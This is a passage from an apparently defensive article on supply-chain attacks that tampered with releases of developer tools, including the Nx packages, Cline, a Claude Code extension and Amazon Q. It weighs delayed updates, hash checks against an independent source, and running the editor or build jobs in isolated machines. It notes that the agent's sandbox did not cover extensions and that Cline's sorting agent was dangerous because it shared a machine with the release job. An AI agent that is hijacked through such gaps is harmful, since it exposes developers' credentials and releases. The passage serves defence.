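Waiting before installing new versions works well against this kind of attack. The altered Nx packages were available for a few hours, Cline's for about eight and the Claude Code extension for about eleven, so a developer whose tools waited a day before accepting new versions would probably have avoided all three. A day's wait would not have been enough for Amazon Q, whose altered version stayed available for several days. Waiting also delays security fixes, so somebody has to approve those by hand. And it doesn't help if an attacker replaces the file for a version that is already old enough to install. The editor can detect the replacement by comparing the file with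 a hash from a source the attacker does not control. Cursor could have used Open VSX, which still had the genuine extension. Plugin4Shell was possible because a similar check was missing.

Isolation limits the damage when other defenses fail. The agent's sandbox did not protect against the altered Claude Code extension because it does not cover extensions. If the whole editor had run in a virtual machine, as Marzouk recommends, the attacker's login would have given access only to that machine, and the developer could have deleted it and started again. Isolation helps on build servers too. Cline's sorting agent would have been far less dangerous on a machine that shared nothing with the job that published releases.
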